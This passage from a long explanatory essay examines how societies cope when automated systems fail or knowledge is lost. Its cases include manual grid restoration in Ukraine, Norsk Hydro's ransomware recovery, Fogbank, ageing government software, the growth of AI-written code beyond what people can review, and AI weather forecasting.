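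The adviser would be harder to silence if one body chose it, another trained it and a third could withdraw it. Its harvest forecasts could go to the legislature, auditors and newspapers on the day they reached the minister, and be publicly scored for accuracy once the crop was in. Outside experts could run a copy of the model and compare its answers with the adviser's. These measures require a government that accepts limits on its power, and such a government probably already hears more bad news than Mao did.

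### Ignorance is easier to mend than refusal

AI advisers are most likely to correct false reports where leaders want the truth and their officials are late, mistaken or afraid to tell them. AI could have shortened the year-long check on China's harvests. With independent images of the fields, it could also have detected the inflated reports of 1958. But it would have saved lives only if the state had lowered quotas when harvests fell.

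An AI adviser could have done much less about Lushan. By July 1959 Mao had already recognised that his policies were starving people and that fear of being labelled a rightist was one of the causes, but he revived the policies anyway. A more accurate adviser would have given him another warning to reject. Officials have likewise received flood warnings and done nothing.

The months after Lushan are harder to judge, because by then Mao's refusal to listen had left him uninformed. An AI system that read the intercepted letters might have told him about Xinyang in January 1960 instead of October. The news changed policy when it reached him, so hearing it nine months earlier could have saved many people. But the system could have read the letters only if the officials who withheld them had allowed it.

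## Working by hand when automation fails, from Ukraine's grid to the cockpit

Mao's government had months to act on bad news, but people who take over from a failed machine may have only hours or minutes, and they have to do the work themselves. Power workers in Ukraine managed this in 2015, as did workers at most of a Norwegian aluminium company's factories in 2019. Both groups relied partly on old equipment or retired staff, which newer systems may not have.

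### Ukraine's grid without its computers

On the afternoon of 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the computers of three regional power companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. They did this by opening circuit breakers at more than 50 substations, according to CyOTE (2025), an American research programme on attacks against industrial equipment. They also damaged computers that staff would have used to close the breakers remotely and restore power, and flooded a call centre with calls so that customers could not report the outage.

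Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training firm that investigated the attack, reported that everyone had power again within three to six hours. One company, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations and reconnected all 80,000 affected customers in less than three and a half hours.

A substation can keep carrying electricity without instructions from a control room. A SANS investigator had seen many companies lose their remote control systems without an outage. The Ukrainian crews therefore only had to return the breakers to their previous positions and then watch over equipment that the control room could no longer manage normally.

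That second part lasted much longer. American officials interviewed the companies' staff for CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* and found that all three companies were still working under constraints. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) dates these findings to 25 February 2016, nine weeks after the attack.

E&E News reports that the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. The companies had kept them when they added remote control. The attackers used remote control to open dozens of breakers in one afternoon, but crews were able to close them by hand that evening.

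SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their grids by hand. This was an expert judgement, as nobody had tested such a company under the same attack. Ukraine's outage was also small by national standards, so it does not show that crews could have restored power to the whole country manually.

### Enough crews, and enough battery

If a power company has to visit 50 substations and each visit takes a crew three hours, including the drive, a single crew would need 150 hours. How long customers wait depends on the number of crews.

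| | 2 crews | 10 crews | 25 crews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substations per crew | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| Hours to finish | 75 | 15 | 6 |
| Substations still waiting after eight hours | 46 | 30 | 0 |

A substation that loses power runs its protective equipment on batteries. In a study by America's energy regulator, FERC (2017), power companies typically designed these batteries to last at least eight hours. Once the batteries run out, a crew might also have to bring a generator.

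Crews also need sleep. The companies in the study mostly planned 12-hour shifts, with a limit of 16 hours in an emergency. Ten crews could barely finish within one emergency shift. Two crews working 12-hour shifts, with nobody to relieve them, would reach the last substation on the seventh day.

FERC began its study partly because of the Ukrainian attack. It asked eight organisations that run parts of the American grid how they would restart after a wide blackout if their remote control systems were down as well. All eight said they could still restart, though more slowly.

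Much of their planning concerned ordinary obstacles. Traffic might stop crews reaching substations, so one organisation had arranged helicopters. Most substations lacked the food, water and toilets for a long stay. A fuel truck might be stuck behind an electric garage door, or unable to fill up because the pump had no power. In some control rooms, staff called "pinners" would track the state of the grid with coloured pins on a paper diagram.

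Some organisations planned to send power-line maintenance and construction workers to read substation meters. One had learned from a training exercise that these workers needed regular refresher courses.

The findings are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the average company would do. FERC chose organisations it considered competent. It relied on documents, visits and discussions, and did not turn off any control systems as a test.

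### Restarting Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. The first generators failed at 12:32 and the collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation, a trade publication. In findings published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, an expert panel blamed a combination of problems, including poor voltage control and generators that disconnected in quick succession.

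Sending crews to close breakers would not have been enough, because no electricity was reaching the breakers. Most power stations need outside power to run their pumps and fans before they can start. A restart therefore begins with imported electricity or with "blackstart" units, which can start on their own. According to R Street Institute's *Low-Energy Fridays*, operators use this first power to start other stations, then reconnect customers gradually to keep supply and demand balanced. If they reconnect too many customers at once, the restored part of the grid may fail again.

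Spain began restoring power using hydroelectric plants and electricity from France and Morocco. Full restoration took 16 hours there and 12 in Portugal. Operators would probably have needed longer without their computers. The American organisations told FERC that they might keep restored areas separate, to stop another failure from spreading, if an attack had disabled their systems and they weren't sure it was over.

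Skilled workers could restore the Iberian grid over an afternoon and a night, but it failed in 90 seconds, too fast for anyone to drive to a substation. A grid needs automatic equipment to respond that quickly, and manual skills are mainly useful afterwards.

### Norsk Hydro's paper orders

Norsk Hydro makes aluminium at about 170 plants. On 19 March 2019 it lost its computer network to ransomware, software that locks a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to unlock them. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) describes employees in 40 countries working with pen and paper. Managers wrote warnings by hand, photographed them and texted the pictures to the plants, where staff had local shops print them.

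Most of the factory machinery could still run because it did not depend directly on the office network, but many plants had lost their order books. At Cressona, Pennsylvania, technicians had metal and working furnaces but did not know what to make. They normally used software to look up which die, the tool that shapes the metal, they needed, and Hydro has more than 50,000 dies.

Staff phoned customers and asked them to resend their orders. Salespeople, who had no working computers, put on safety gear and carried printed orders to the factory floor, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*.

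A plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium had hardly any trouble. Its sales manager distrusted the computer system, so every Monday he printed all the orders and put them in a ring binder. The binder cost almost nothing, and it worked because he kept updating it even when nobody needed it.

A fallback can be useful without being exact. Hydro had 5,000 employees in Brazil who expected their wages within two days, and banks refused to connect to its network, so the company copied the previous month's payments and removed people who had left. Its chief information officer estimated that the result was about 90 percent accurate.

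Hydro reported that its hardest-hit division, which shapes aluminium into parts, was running at about half its normal capacity two days after the attack. A week later, most of the division was at 80 to 85 percent, according to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*, but its building-products unit was still at 40 to 50 percent. The company's other divisions were producing at close to normal levels, some with much more manual work. The attack eventually cost about $71 million. It did not reach Hydro's power stations because Norwegian rules require their systems to be separate from the company's office network.

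Some of Hydro's machines were harder to run by hand. They had become so automated that no current employee had experience operating them manually, according to Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, in the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. Retired workers came back and offered their expertise. Hydro concluded that it had automated too much in some places and that it made sense to restore some manual controls.

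The retirees' part in the recovery is easy to exaggerate. Molland would not go as far as the headlines that credited pensioners with saving the company, and BloombergQuint describes retirees at one Norwegian plant helping to print and sort orders. A company also cannot count on such help for long, because if none of its current workers have run a machine by hand, few of its retirees will have done so in 20 years.

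### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, using examples mainly from industrial plants and aircraft.

She argued that designers often automate a job because they think people are unreliable, but they can automate only the parts they know how to. They leave the rest to a human operator, including situations they could not work out or did not foresee. The operator therefore has to watch the machine most of the time and take over when it can't handle a situation.

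People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research in which even motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Taking over from the automation is also difficult. Skills fade without use, and an operator who steps in has to work out what the process has just been doing, which someone already controlling it would know. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator may need more skill than operators did when they ran the whole process by hand.

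Better automation gives operators less practice at working by hand. If a machine fails once every 50 shifts, an operator who works 200 shifts a year will take over from it four times a year. If engineers make the machine 40 times more reliable, she will take over once every ten years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

She also warned that the first operators of an automated plant rely on skills they learned by running it by hand, and that their successors have no chance to learn them that way. By 2019, such successors seem to have been running Hydro's machines.

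Her argument does not show that automation makes a system more dangerous. If failures become 40 times rarer and operators become twice as likely to mishandle each one, the number of mishandled failures still falls to a twentieth of what it was. But the remaining failures will be harder to manage, and an organisation that looks only at the falling number of failures may cut the training that limits their damage.

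Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short time each shift. Where that is too risky or expensive, they can practise on a simulator, although programmers can't include faults that nobody has imagined.

### Pilots who could still fly

An airline pilot has much less time than an aluminium worker to recover a forgotten skill. In June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew pulled the nose up until the wings lost lift, known as a stall, and did not recognise it. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

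In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues published a study of which flying skills fade. They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, with different amounts of automation. They graded the pilots' performance and asked them what they were thinking about.

The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even among those who said they seldom practised them. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next, and recognising that an instrument had failed.

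Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on these mental tasks. Casner and colleagues inferred from this that pilots may keep such skills if they stay actively involved in supervising the automation. The study can't establish that, because pilots who found the tasks hard may have differed in other ways. It was also small and did not test the same pilots before they began using automation. All airline pilots first learn to fly in simple aircraft, so the result may not hold for workers who have never done their job by hand.

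The difference between physical skill and knowing what to do next also helps explain the earlier cases. Closing a breaker is fairly simple, but Ukraine's crews had to know where to go and which breakers to close. Cressona's workers could shape aluminium but had no list of what to shape.

Regulators have since required more practice. A 2013 rule from the US Federal Aviation Administration gave US airlines until March 2019 to begin training pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls, fly by hand with unreliable speed readings, and fly departures and arrivals manually. In 2022 the agency also advised airlines to give pilots chances to fly by hand and to teach monitoring as a distinct skill.

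The required exercises mainly cover aircraft handling, which was the stronger skill of the pilots in Casner's study. But flying a whole arrival by hand also makes pilots plan the next step.

### What an AI service would need

The grid, the factories and the cockpit suggest five things that a manual fallback needs.

- People, in sufficient numbers and close enough to reach the work.
- Practice, including practice at deciding what to do next.
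- Tools that work without the failed system, such as hand-operated switches, charged batteries or a binder of current orders.
- Local authority, so that staff can act when they can't reach the centre. At one organisation in FERC's study, workers at blackstart power stations may start their generators without waiting for a call, but may not connect them to the grid until someone tells them to.
- Time, because the work has to be able to wait until people take over.

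The table applies these needs to three services that use AI. The entries are general judgements, and a particular hospital or lender could be better or worse prepared.

| | Colonoscopy with AI markers | Lender that has dismissed its credit officers | Driverless taxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes, the doctor is in the room | No | A few remote staff for many cars |
| Practice | Yes, if doctors sometimes work without AI | No | Mostly with single cars in difficulty |
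| Tools | Yes, the camera works without AI | Perhaps old forms and rules | Limited, if cars need a network connection |
| Local authority | Yes | Unlikely | Limited, with no driver in the car |
| Time | Usually days or weeks | Usually days | Seconds or minutes |

The lender has time but no staff, so it might spend an outage hiring. Driverless taxis have the opposite problem. In December 2025, a power cut turned off many traffic lights in San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the road. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes sent a request to a remote worker for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that the workers fell behind.

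Waymo's human fallback for its cars was presumably adequate on most days. But like the power company with two crews, Waymo had too few people for a failure that affected everything at once.

### Giving up a fallback on purpose

Britain's telephone companies plan to close the analogue phone network by the end of January 2027. A traditional phone keeps working when the house has no power because it draws electricity through its copper line from the telephone exchange, which has batteries and generators. Its replacement sends calls over the internet through a router that needs mains electricity.

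This matters most to people in places with poor mobile coverage and people who wear alarms that call for help over the phone line. Ofcom, the communications regulator, expects companies to offer customers who depend on their landline a way to call the emergency services for at least an hour during a power cut. An hour is long enough for many ordinary faults, but Storm Arwen in 2021 left some British homes without power for more than a week.

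The companies also have a good reason to close the old network. Its equipment is wearing out and spare parts are hard to find, so it would become a less reliable fallback each year even if they kept it. It is better to compare the cost of keeping it with the cost of larger batteries for the people who need them.

American power companies have had a similar argument since the attack on Ukraine's grid. Tom Fanning, then head of the utility Southern Company, said the industry could be run manually because "we used to do it." Others told E&E News that this was not a general solution. Marty Edwards, who led the US government's response team for attacks on industrial controls, pointed out that manual control is harder for a company whose equipment is spread across several states. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said it would be "a step backward" to return to manual operation at the expense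 of better digital defences.

The cost of keeping extra crews depends largely on what they do on ordinary days. In the invented example, the average wait at a substation is 39 hours with two crews and nine hours with ten. If an hour without power costs $20,000 per substation, the eight extra crews save $30 million in each such outage. If one happens every 20 years, that is worth $1.5 million a year. Eight two-person crews cost $1.6 million a year at $100,000 per person, so keeping them only for emergencies would cost slightly more than it saves. If they spend most of their time on repairs that the company needs anyway, the fallback adds little cost.

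Some services handle too much work for any affordable number of people to take over. Suppose a bank uses AI to check ten million card payments a day for fraud. If a person took two minutes to check each one, the bank would need more than 40,000 staff working eight-hour days. It could instead keep an older program with simple fixed rules, such as refusing large payments from new places, and accept more fraud and more angry customers until the AI was working again. Staff could then check only the most urgent refusals.

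The United States is keeping a smaller fallback of this kind for aviation. Most aircraft now navigate by satellite, and the Federal Aviation Administration is closing about a third of its older radio beacons. It is keeping enough of them that a pilot who loses the satellite signal over the mainland United States should be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where she can land without it.

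## A forgotten warhead material, old government software and AI-written code

An old radio beacon is a useful fallback only while someone knows how to repair it. In 2007 the American agency in charge of nuclear warheads could not make usable batches of a material that the country had produced in the 1980s. Other federal agencies rely on programs up to 60 years old, some written in languages that fewer and fewer people know. AI might help people understand such systems again, but it also writes new code much faster than anyone can read it.

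### Making Fogbank a second time

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads, including the W76, which the Navy carries on submarines. Production stopped in the 1990s. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, later needed more Fogbank for a programme to make the W76 last another 20 to 30 years.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later investigated the programme. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) reports that there were few records of how workers had made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant was still standing.

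NNSA recognised the risk in 2000 and made a sensible plan. The agency would open a new plant in March 2005, giving staff two years to relearn the process before full production. In the meantime, staff would practise in the pilot plant and researchers would develop a substitute material.

All three parts of the plan went wrong. The pilot plant lost its funding after 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads, and did less work than planned after it restarted. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules that the programme's manager had no power to settle. NNSA dropped the substitute in 2000, partly because the Navy preferred a material already used in nuclear tests, and partly because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. In a review of an earlier warhead programme, NNSA had warned against assuming that it could repeat a process just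 because it had done so once.

In March 2007 staff discovered problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to solve them in time, and NNSA finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, of which about $22 million went to fixing production and $23 million to the substitute. The other $24 million kept the assembly plant ready and its technicians in practice until there were warheads to assemble.

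### The ingredient nobody knew about

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, explained the problem in a 2009 article, "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained". The campaign group NukeWatch summed up the finding in *Curating the Stockpile* as "It's the impurity, stupid!" The makers of the original Fogbank had unknowingly relied on an impurity in it.

Suppose a baker writes down her recipe exactly, and someone in another town follows it and gets flat loaves. Minerals in her well water had helped her dough rise, but she had never had a reason to think about the water. She could record only what she knew, so a longer recipe would not have helped, and asking her after she retired might not have either.

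The Fogbank problem therefore differs from the loss of tacit knowledge, such as a potter's feel for clay, because part of what made the process work was in the materials rather than in anyone's head. A plant that kept running could have preserved that part without anyone noticing, but once the plant had closed, staff had to identify it by experiment.

NNSA denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In answers reprinted in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it says it never lost the recipe and that its difficulties were to be expected when building a new plant for a complex material. But it agrees that the departure of experienced staff made the work harder, so its account is closer to GAO's than it first appears.

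Bad management was also much to blame. GAO points out that the plant was delayed by about a year, almost exactly as long as the warhead. In another commentary, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation interprets GAO's findings as evidence that poor planning mattered at least as much as lost knowledge.

The plant started in about spring 2006, and NNSA says it had been making good Fogbank since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took roughly two years, which is what NNSA had originally allowed. This suggests that NNSA needed the two years because the knowledge had been lost, but missed its deadline because the plant started late.

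NNSA says the new Fogbank is at least as good as the old. Fogbank's original makers, unlike the last writers of Linear B, left behind an institution that still wanted the product and could pay for years of experiments. Los Alamos now treats passing on knowledge as a job in itself. A magazine from Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes new ways of teaching staff about weapons and a research centre that preserves knowledge.

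### Old programs on new computers

A program can keep running long after its authors have gone, because software doesn't decay as a closed factory does. The American government spends more than $100 billion a year on information technology, about 80 percent of it on operating and maintaining existing systems. For *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies which systems they most needed to replace, and picked out the 11 in greatest need from a list of 69. These 11 are between 23 and 60 years old and together cost about $754 million a year to run. The table shows six of them.

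| What the system does | Age of system | Age of oldest hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Manages defence contracts | 60 years | 2 years |
| Processes taxes | 59 years | 1 year |
| Supports patient care and administration | 55 years | 1 year |
| Processes taxes (a second system) | 51 years | 6 months |
| Monitors radiation | 51 years | 16 years |
| Helps run dams and power plants | 23 years | 23 years |

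The Treasury's two tax systems are more than 50 years old but run on nearly new computers. Buying a new machine is much easier than replacing a program whose rules have built up over decades.

Eight of the 11 systems use old programming languages. The best known is COBOL, which dates from the late 1950s and is still common in banking and government. GAO says agencies have had trouble finding people who know these languages and may have to pay them extra. Companies have old software too. The consultancy McKinsey estimates that as much as 70 percent of the software used by America's 500 largest companies is at least 20 years old, according to Insurance Journal's *The Race to Fix Aging Computer Systems Heats Up With AI’s Help* (2025).

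Replacing such systems is slow. In 2019, GAO named ten that urgently needed replacing, and by February 2025 agencies had finished three. They expect to finish another in 2035. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records after 2001. It began a fourth in 2017 and paused the rollout in 2023, after reaching five medical centres, because doctors and patients complained.

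Too few staff can also keep an old system in use. The Department of Education's student aid office planned to retire two old systems but fell behind, and officials blamed staff shortages and excessive workloads, among other causes. The office was short of staff in general, rather than COBOL experts in particular. According to GAO, keeping one of the systems longer than planned would cost at least $26.5 million.

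GAO lists missing expertise, scarce parts and growing traffic among the difficulties with the Federal Aviation Administration's old air traffic control systems. In 2024 it found that 105 of the FAA's 138 systems were unsustainable or might become so. More than 400 FAA sites still use floppy disks, which the FAA plans to stop using by 2028, according to Venkatesan's article in the Hindustan Times.

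None of this shows that a lack of experts has caused a major outage. An old program can be very reliable because decades of use have exposed most of its errors, but a lack of experts becomes dangerous when somebody has to change the program.

### Why people put off upkeep

Maintenance debt is the work of maintaining and understanding a system that will cost more later because people have put it off. The Nextgov opinion piece *Legacy government systems enter the AI era* (2025) compares the growth of this debt in government to compound interest. The debt does sometimes grow that way, but putting off the work can also be a reasonable choice.

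Suppose a programmer could fully explain her program in 200 hours of writing, and that without this explanation her successor would need 1,000 hours to work out how to change it. If there is only a one in ten chance that anyone will ever change the program, leaving it unexplained takes an extra 100 hours on average, so she is right to skip the writing. But if the program calculates income tax, which changes almost every year, someone will certainly need those 1,000 hours.

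The manager who saves the 200 hours has often changed jobs by the time anyone has to spend the 1,000. Kevin Walsh of GAO (2025) said of old federal systems, "We've been kicking this can down the road." A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make agencies list all their old systems and write five-year plans for them, according to CGI (2026), a technology company. The lists would at least show Congress how much work agencies have put off, though they would not supply the programmers to do it.

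### Naur's idea of a dead program

If the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur was right, the successor's 1,000 hours would be hard to avoid even with good documents. In *Programming as Theory Building*, Naur (1985) argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding of how their program solves a problem in the world, which he called a theory. Barn and Clark explain that he took the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. For Ryle, a person who has a theory can do something and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

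On this view, a program lives while a team with that understanding is in charge of it, and dies when the team breaks up. A dead program can still run and produce useful results. Naur wrote that its death becomes visible when people ask for changes and nobody can respond intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory.

Naur thought documents could not do this alone, because programmers have to recognize when a new request resembles something the program already does. In a passage quoted in a summary of *Programming as Theory Building*, he compared such similarities to those between faces, tunes or the tastes of wine, which nobody can reduce to written criteria.

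His main example was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can follow. One team wrote it, and a second team set out to extend it. The second team had the full documentation and advice from the first, but several times it proposed patches that would have spoiled the design. The first team saw the problem at once and suggested simple changes that used what was already there.

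A few cases from one man's experience can't establish how much documents help, and Naur's claim may be too strong. NNSA made Fogbank again with few records and almost none of the original experts. A programmer also has an advantage NNSA lacked, because the code specifies everything the program does.

The code usually omits the reason for what it does. A programmer might find that a tax program adds three days to every payment date from one county. This could be a mistake or the result of a 1974 court order that still applies. She can understand exactly what the line does without knowing whether it is safe to delete.

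### Twice the code for the same reviewers

AI now writes much of the new code. Google said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written over 80 percent of the code it added to its products and systems in May. Both companies sell AI coding tools and counted the code themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations and found traces of AI in 17 percent of proposed changes by the end of the study period. The true share must be higher, because AI-written code is often unlabelled.

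Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague is supposed to read before it becomes part of the main program. This check catches errors and also means at least two people have understood the change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose head of technology told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It draws on records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its target in the tenth month, by which time its own labels attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI. Each developer's output rose by about 12 percent when they started using AI and then kept growing with use.

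The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by people fell from 89 to 68 percent. At those rates, a team that used to submit 100 changes a week and review 89 of them would now submit 200 and review 136. Its reviewers would read about 50 percent more changes, but the number that no colleague read would rise from 11 to 64. More of the human reviews were also approvals without a comment.

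The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed level, as did fixes after a change had gone in. This is good evidence against an immediate fall in quality, though a level share still means about twice as many reversals when there are twice as many changes. Developers mostly reverse changes when something breaks soon, so reversals would not show whether a developer in 2030 will understand code from 2026. The company also had an unlimited budget for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them, so other companies may see smaller gains.

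Public projects show less human checking where automation is heavy, but the cause is less clear. In the comprehension audit study, people reviewed about 80 percent of changes without traces of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with such traces. The gap disappeared after suitable weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it. Among contributors the study calls "fleet operators", the review rate was already only about 50 percent in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later fell below 30 percent.

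*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI tool together were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own any of the code they were changing. Their changes were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun is a tool that runs programs written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought the project in December 2025. Bun kept crashing because of errors in how it reserved and released memory. It was written mostly in a language called Zig. Another language, Rust, has a compiler that rejects many such errors in ordinary code.

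Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that a small team would have needed a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig. He used an early version of an Anthropic model and had a Rust version within 11 days. Many copies of the model worked at once. One copy translated a file, and at least two others checked the new code for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The first draft did not work. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the model then fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours.

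Nobody could have read it all in that time. Assuming a person reads 400 lines an hour, the original code would take about 1,340 hours to read, or eight months of full-time work. The rewrite added more than a million lines, which would take over 2,500 hours. At its fastest, the model wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and keeping up would have taken 195 readers.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's tests, which make about a million checks and work regardless of the language Bun is written in. He also spent most of the 11 days watching the output, and when he found a mistake he changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, and Sumner says that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a faster start on some computers. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found signs of the new version in his own copy of Claude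 Code. This supports the claim that people were using it, but doesn't show how many faults it has.

Programmers almost never read the machine instructions that their compilers produce. They manage well without doing so because a compiler follows fixed rules that engineers can check once and rely on afterwards. An AI model may translate two similar passages differently, so checking one gives engineers less reason to trust the other unread.

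Sumner took another precaution that Naur would probably have noticed. He asked for a close, line-by-line translation so that his team could still maintain the result, and planned to tidy it later. The people who understood the old version could therefore follow the new one. A 59-year-old tax system may have neither its authors nor a million tests, so Bun's success is weak evidence of how well the same method would work there.

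### Whether AI pays off the debt or adds to it

AI also gives reason for optimism, because it can read every line of a neglected system and answer questions about it at any hour. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 percent of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. An AI model that could explain a COBOL program, write tests for it and translate it would save a new team much of the 1,000 hours. It might even meet Naur's standard if it could respond intelligently to requests for changes.

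But the model can find only what someone has written down. It could show the programmer that her tax program adds three days for one county. Unless the court order is in the program's files, though, any explanation it gave for the extra days would be a guess, and a plausible guess might be worse than none. He and colleagues found that AI hardly raised output in the company's older code, where help with understanding would be most valuable. This may be because nobody wrote down the reasons for that code, or because developers had fewer new features to build there.

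The pessimistic reading is that companies will acquire large systems that were never alive in Naur's sense, because no person ever understood them. The learning experiment supports this reading, since programmers who had AI did worst on questions about finding errors. He and colleagues cite research in which AI weakened developers' understanding of their code and left more of the upkeep to a shrinking group of experienced reviewers. They also cite a controlled experiment that found no disadvantage for developers who later took over code written with AI's help. Both results could be true if AI writes clear code that its owners don't bother to learn.

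Three measurements, unlike counts of code written or pull requests merged, could settle the matter if companies tracked them for several years and compared AI-written code with human-written code of similar size and purpose.

| Measurement | If AI makes systems easier to maintain | If AI adds to the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults per 1,000 changes, counted after two years | Level or falling | Rising |
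| Time to find and repair a fault | Falling, including in old code | Rising as the people who approved the code leave |
| Time to repair a fault without AI | About the same as for human-written code | Much longer |

Companies already collect most of the data for the first two rows. They would need to count total faults as well as faults per change, because every fault harms customers. A bad software update like CrowdStrike's would count as only one fault, so the records should include how many people each fault affected.

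Hardly anyone measures the third row, which requires a deliberate test. Venkatesan suggests that managers, before laying people off, should be able to name who would fix a system at three in the morning. A company could plant a harmless fault in a copy of an AI-written program, switch off the AI and time that person's repair. If a repair that takes her two hours with AI takes five without it, the company can cope with an outage at its AI supplier. If it takes three weeks, the company has to keep a second AI model available or pay someone to learn the program before it breaks.

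## Storm and flood warnings made with AI, and what people did with them

Anyone can check a weather forecast within days, while it may take years to learn whether people can maintain AI-written code. Weather services have scored their forecasts for decades, and in 2025 Europe's main forecasting centre and the US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in their daily work. Their results are some of the best evidence that AI can help societies adapt to danger, though a forecast protects people only if somebody acts on it.

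### Learning the weather from its past

A traditional weather model divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes. A supercomputer uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how conditions in each box will change over the next few minutes. It then repeats the calculation until the forecast extends to next week.

An AI model usually has no such equations. During training, it receives the state of the atmosphere at one moment and predicts the state a few hours later. The training program compares this prediction with what happened and adjusts the numbers inside the model to reduce the error. Lang and Magnusson explain in *AIFS ENS becomes operational* that the finished model uses each prediction as the starting point for the next.

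The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has an AI model called AIFS. According to *MAUSAM* (2025), which tests AI models on the South Asian monsoon, AIFS works in six-hour steps and was first trained on records for 1979 to 2018. Those records cover about 58,000 steps. Google DeepMind's hurricane model was trained on global weather history and 45 years of cyclone records, according to Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out, but for very different reasons* (2025).

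Once trained, AIFS produces a forecast about ten times faster than ECMWF's physics-based model and uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. But it still depends on physics-based models. Scientists use one to fill the gaps between past measurements, and ECMWF prepares the starting conditions for each new forecast in much the same way.

Early AI models also tended to blur small features. Suppose a storm with winds of 40 metres per second is equally likely to hit either of two towns, the other will stay calm, and training penalises the square of each error. Picking one town gives a penalty of zero if the guess is right and 3,200 if it is wrong, or 1,600 on average. Predicting 20 metres per second for both towns always gives a penalty of 800. Training therefore favours a forecast of two moderate storms, which cannot happen. ECMWF now also runs a version that makes 51 slightly different forecasts,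 so some can show the full storm in one town and some in the other.

### The scores from 2025 and 2026

ECMWF put AIFS into regular service on 25 February 2025 and runs it alongside the physics-based model, according to *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS had errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics-based model's on most measures, up to 15 days ahead. For rainfall, AIFS gained up to a day, so its five-day forecast could be as good as the physics-based model's four-day forecast. AIFS did this in a year when the physics-based model made its largest improvement in over a decade.

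An updated AIFS also forecasts ocean waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports wave-height errors about 10 percent lower than those of ECMWF's existing forecasts, again a gain of roughly a day in lead time.

The table shows how far forecasts of a storm's centre were from its actual position in the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season. The distances, converted to kilometres, come from the *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026).

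| Days ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | European physics model | American physics model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | 49 | 70 | 85 |
| 2 | 91 | 77 | 121 | 146 |
| 3 | 151 | 123 | 190 | 238 |
| 5 | 312 | 321 | 323 | 671 |

DeepMind's model did best on forecasts up to three days ahead. In the eastern Pacific it also did much better at five days, with an average error of 162 kilometres against 207 for the official forecast. These averages cover one season, except for its first few storms, which came before the model was available. They also don't compare AI with forecasters working without it, because the National Hurricane Center's forecasters began using AI models as guidance that year.

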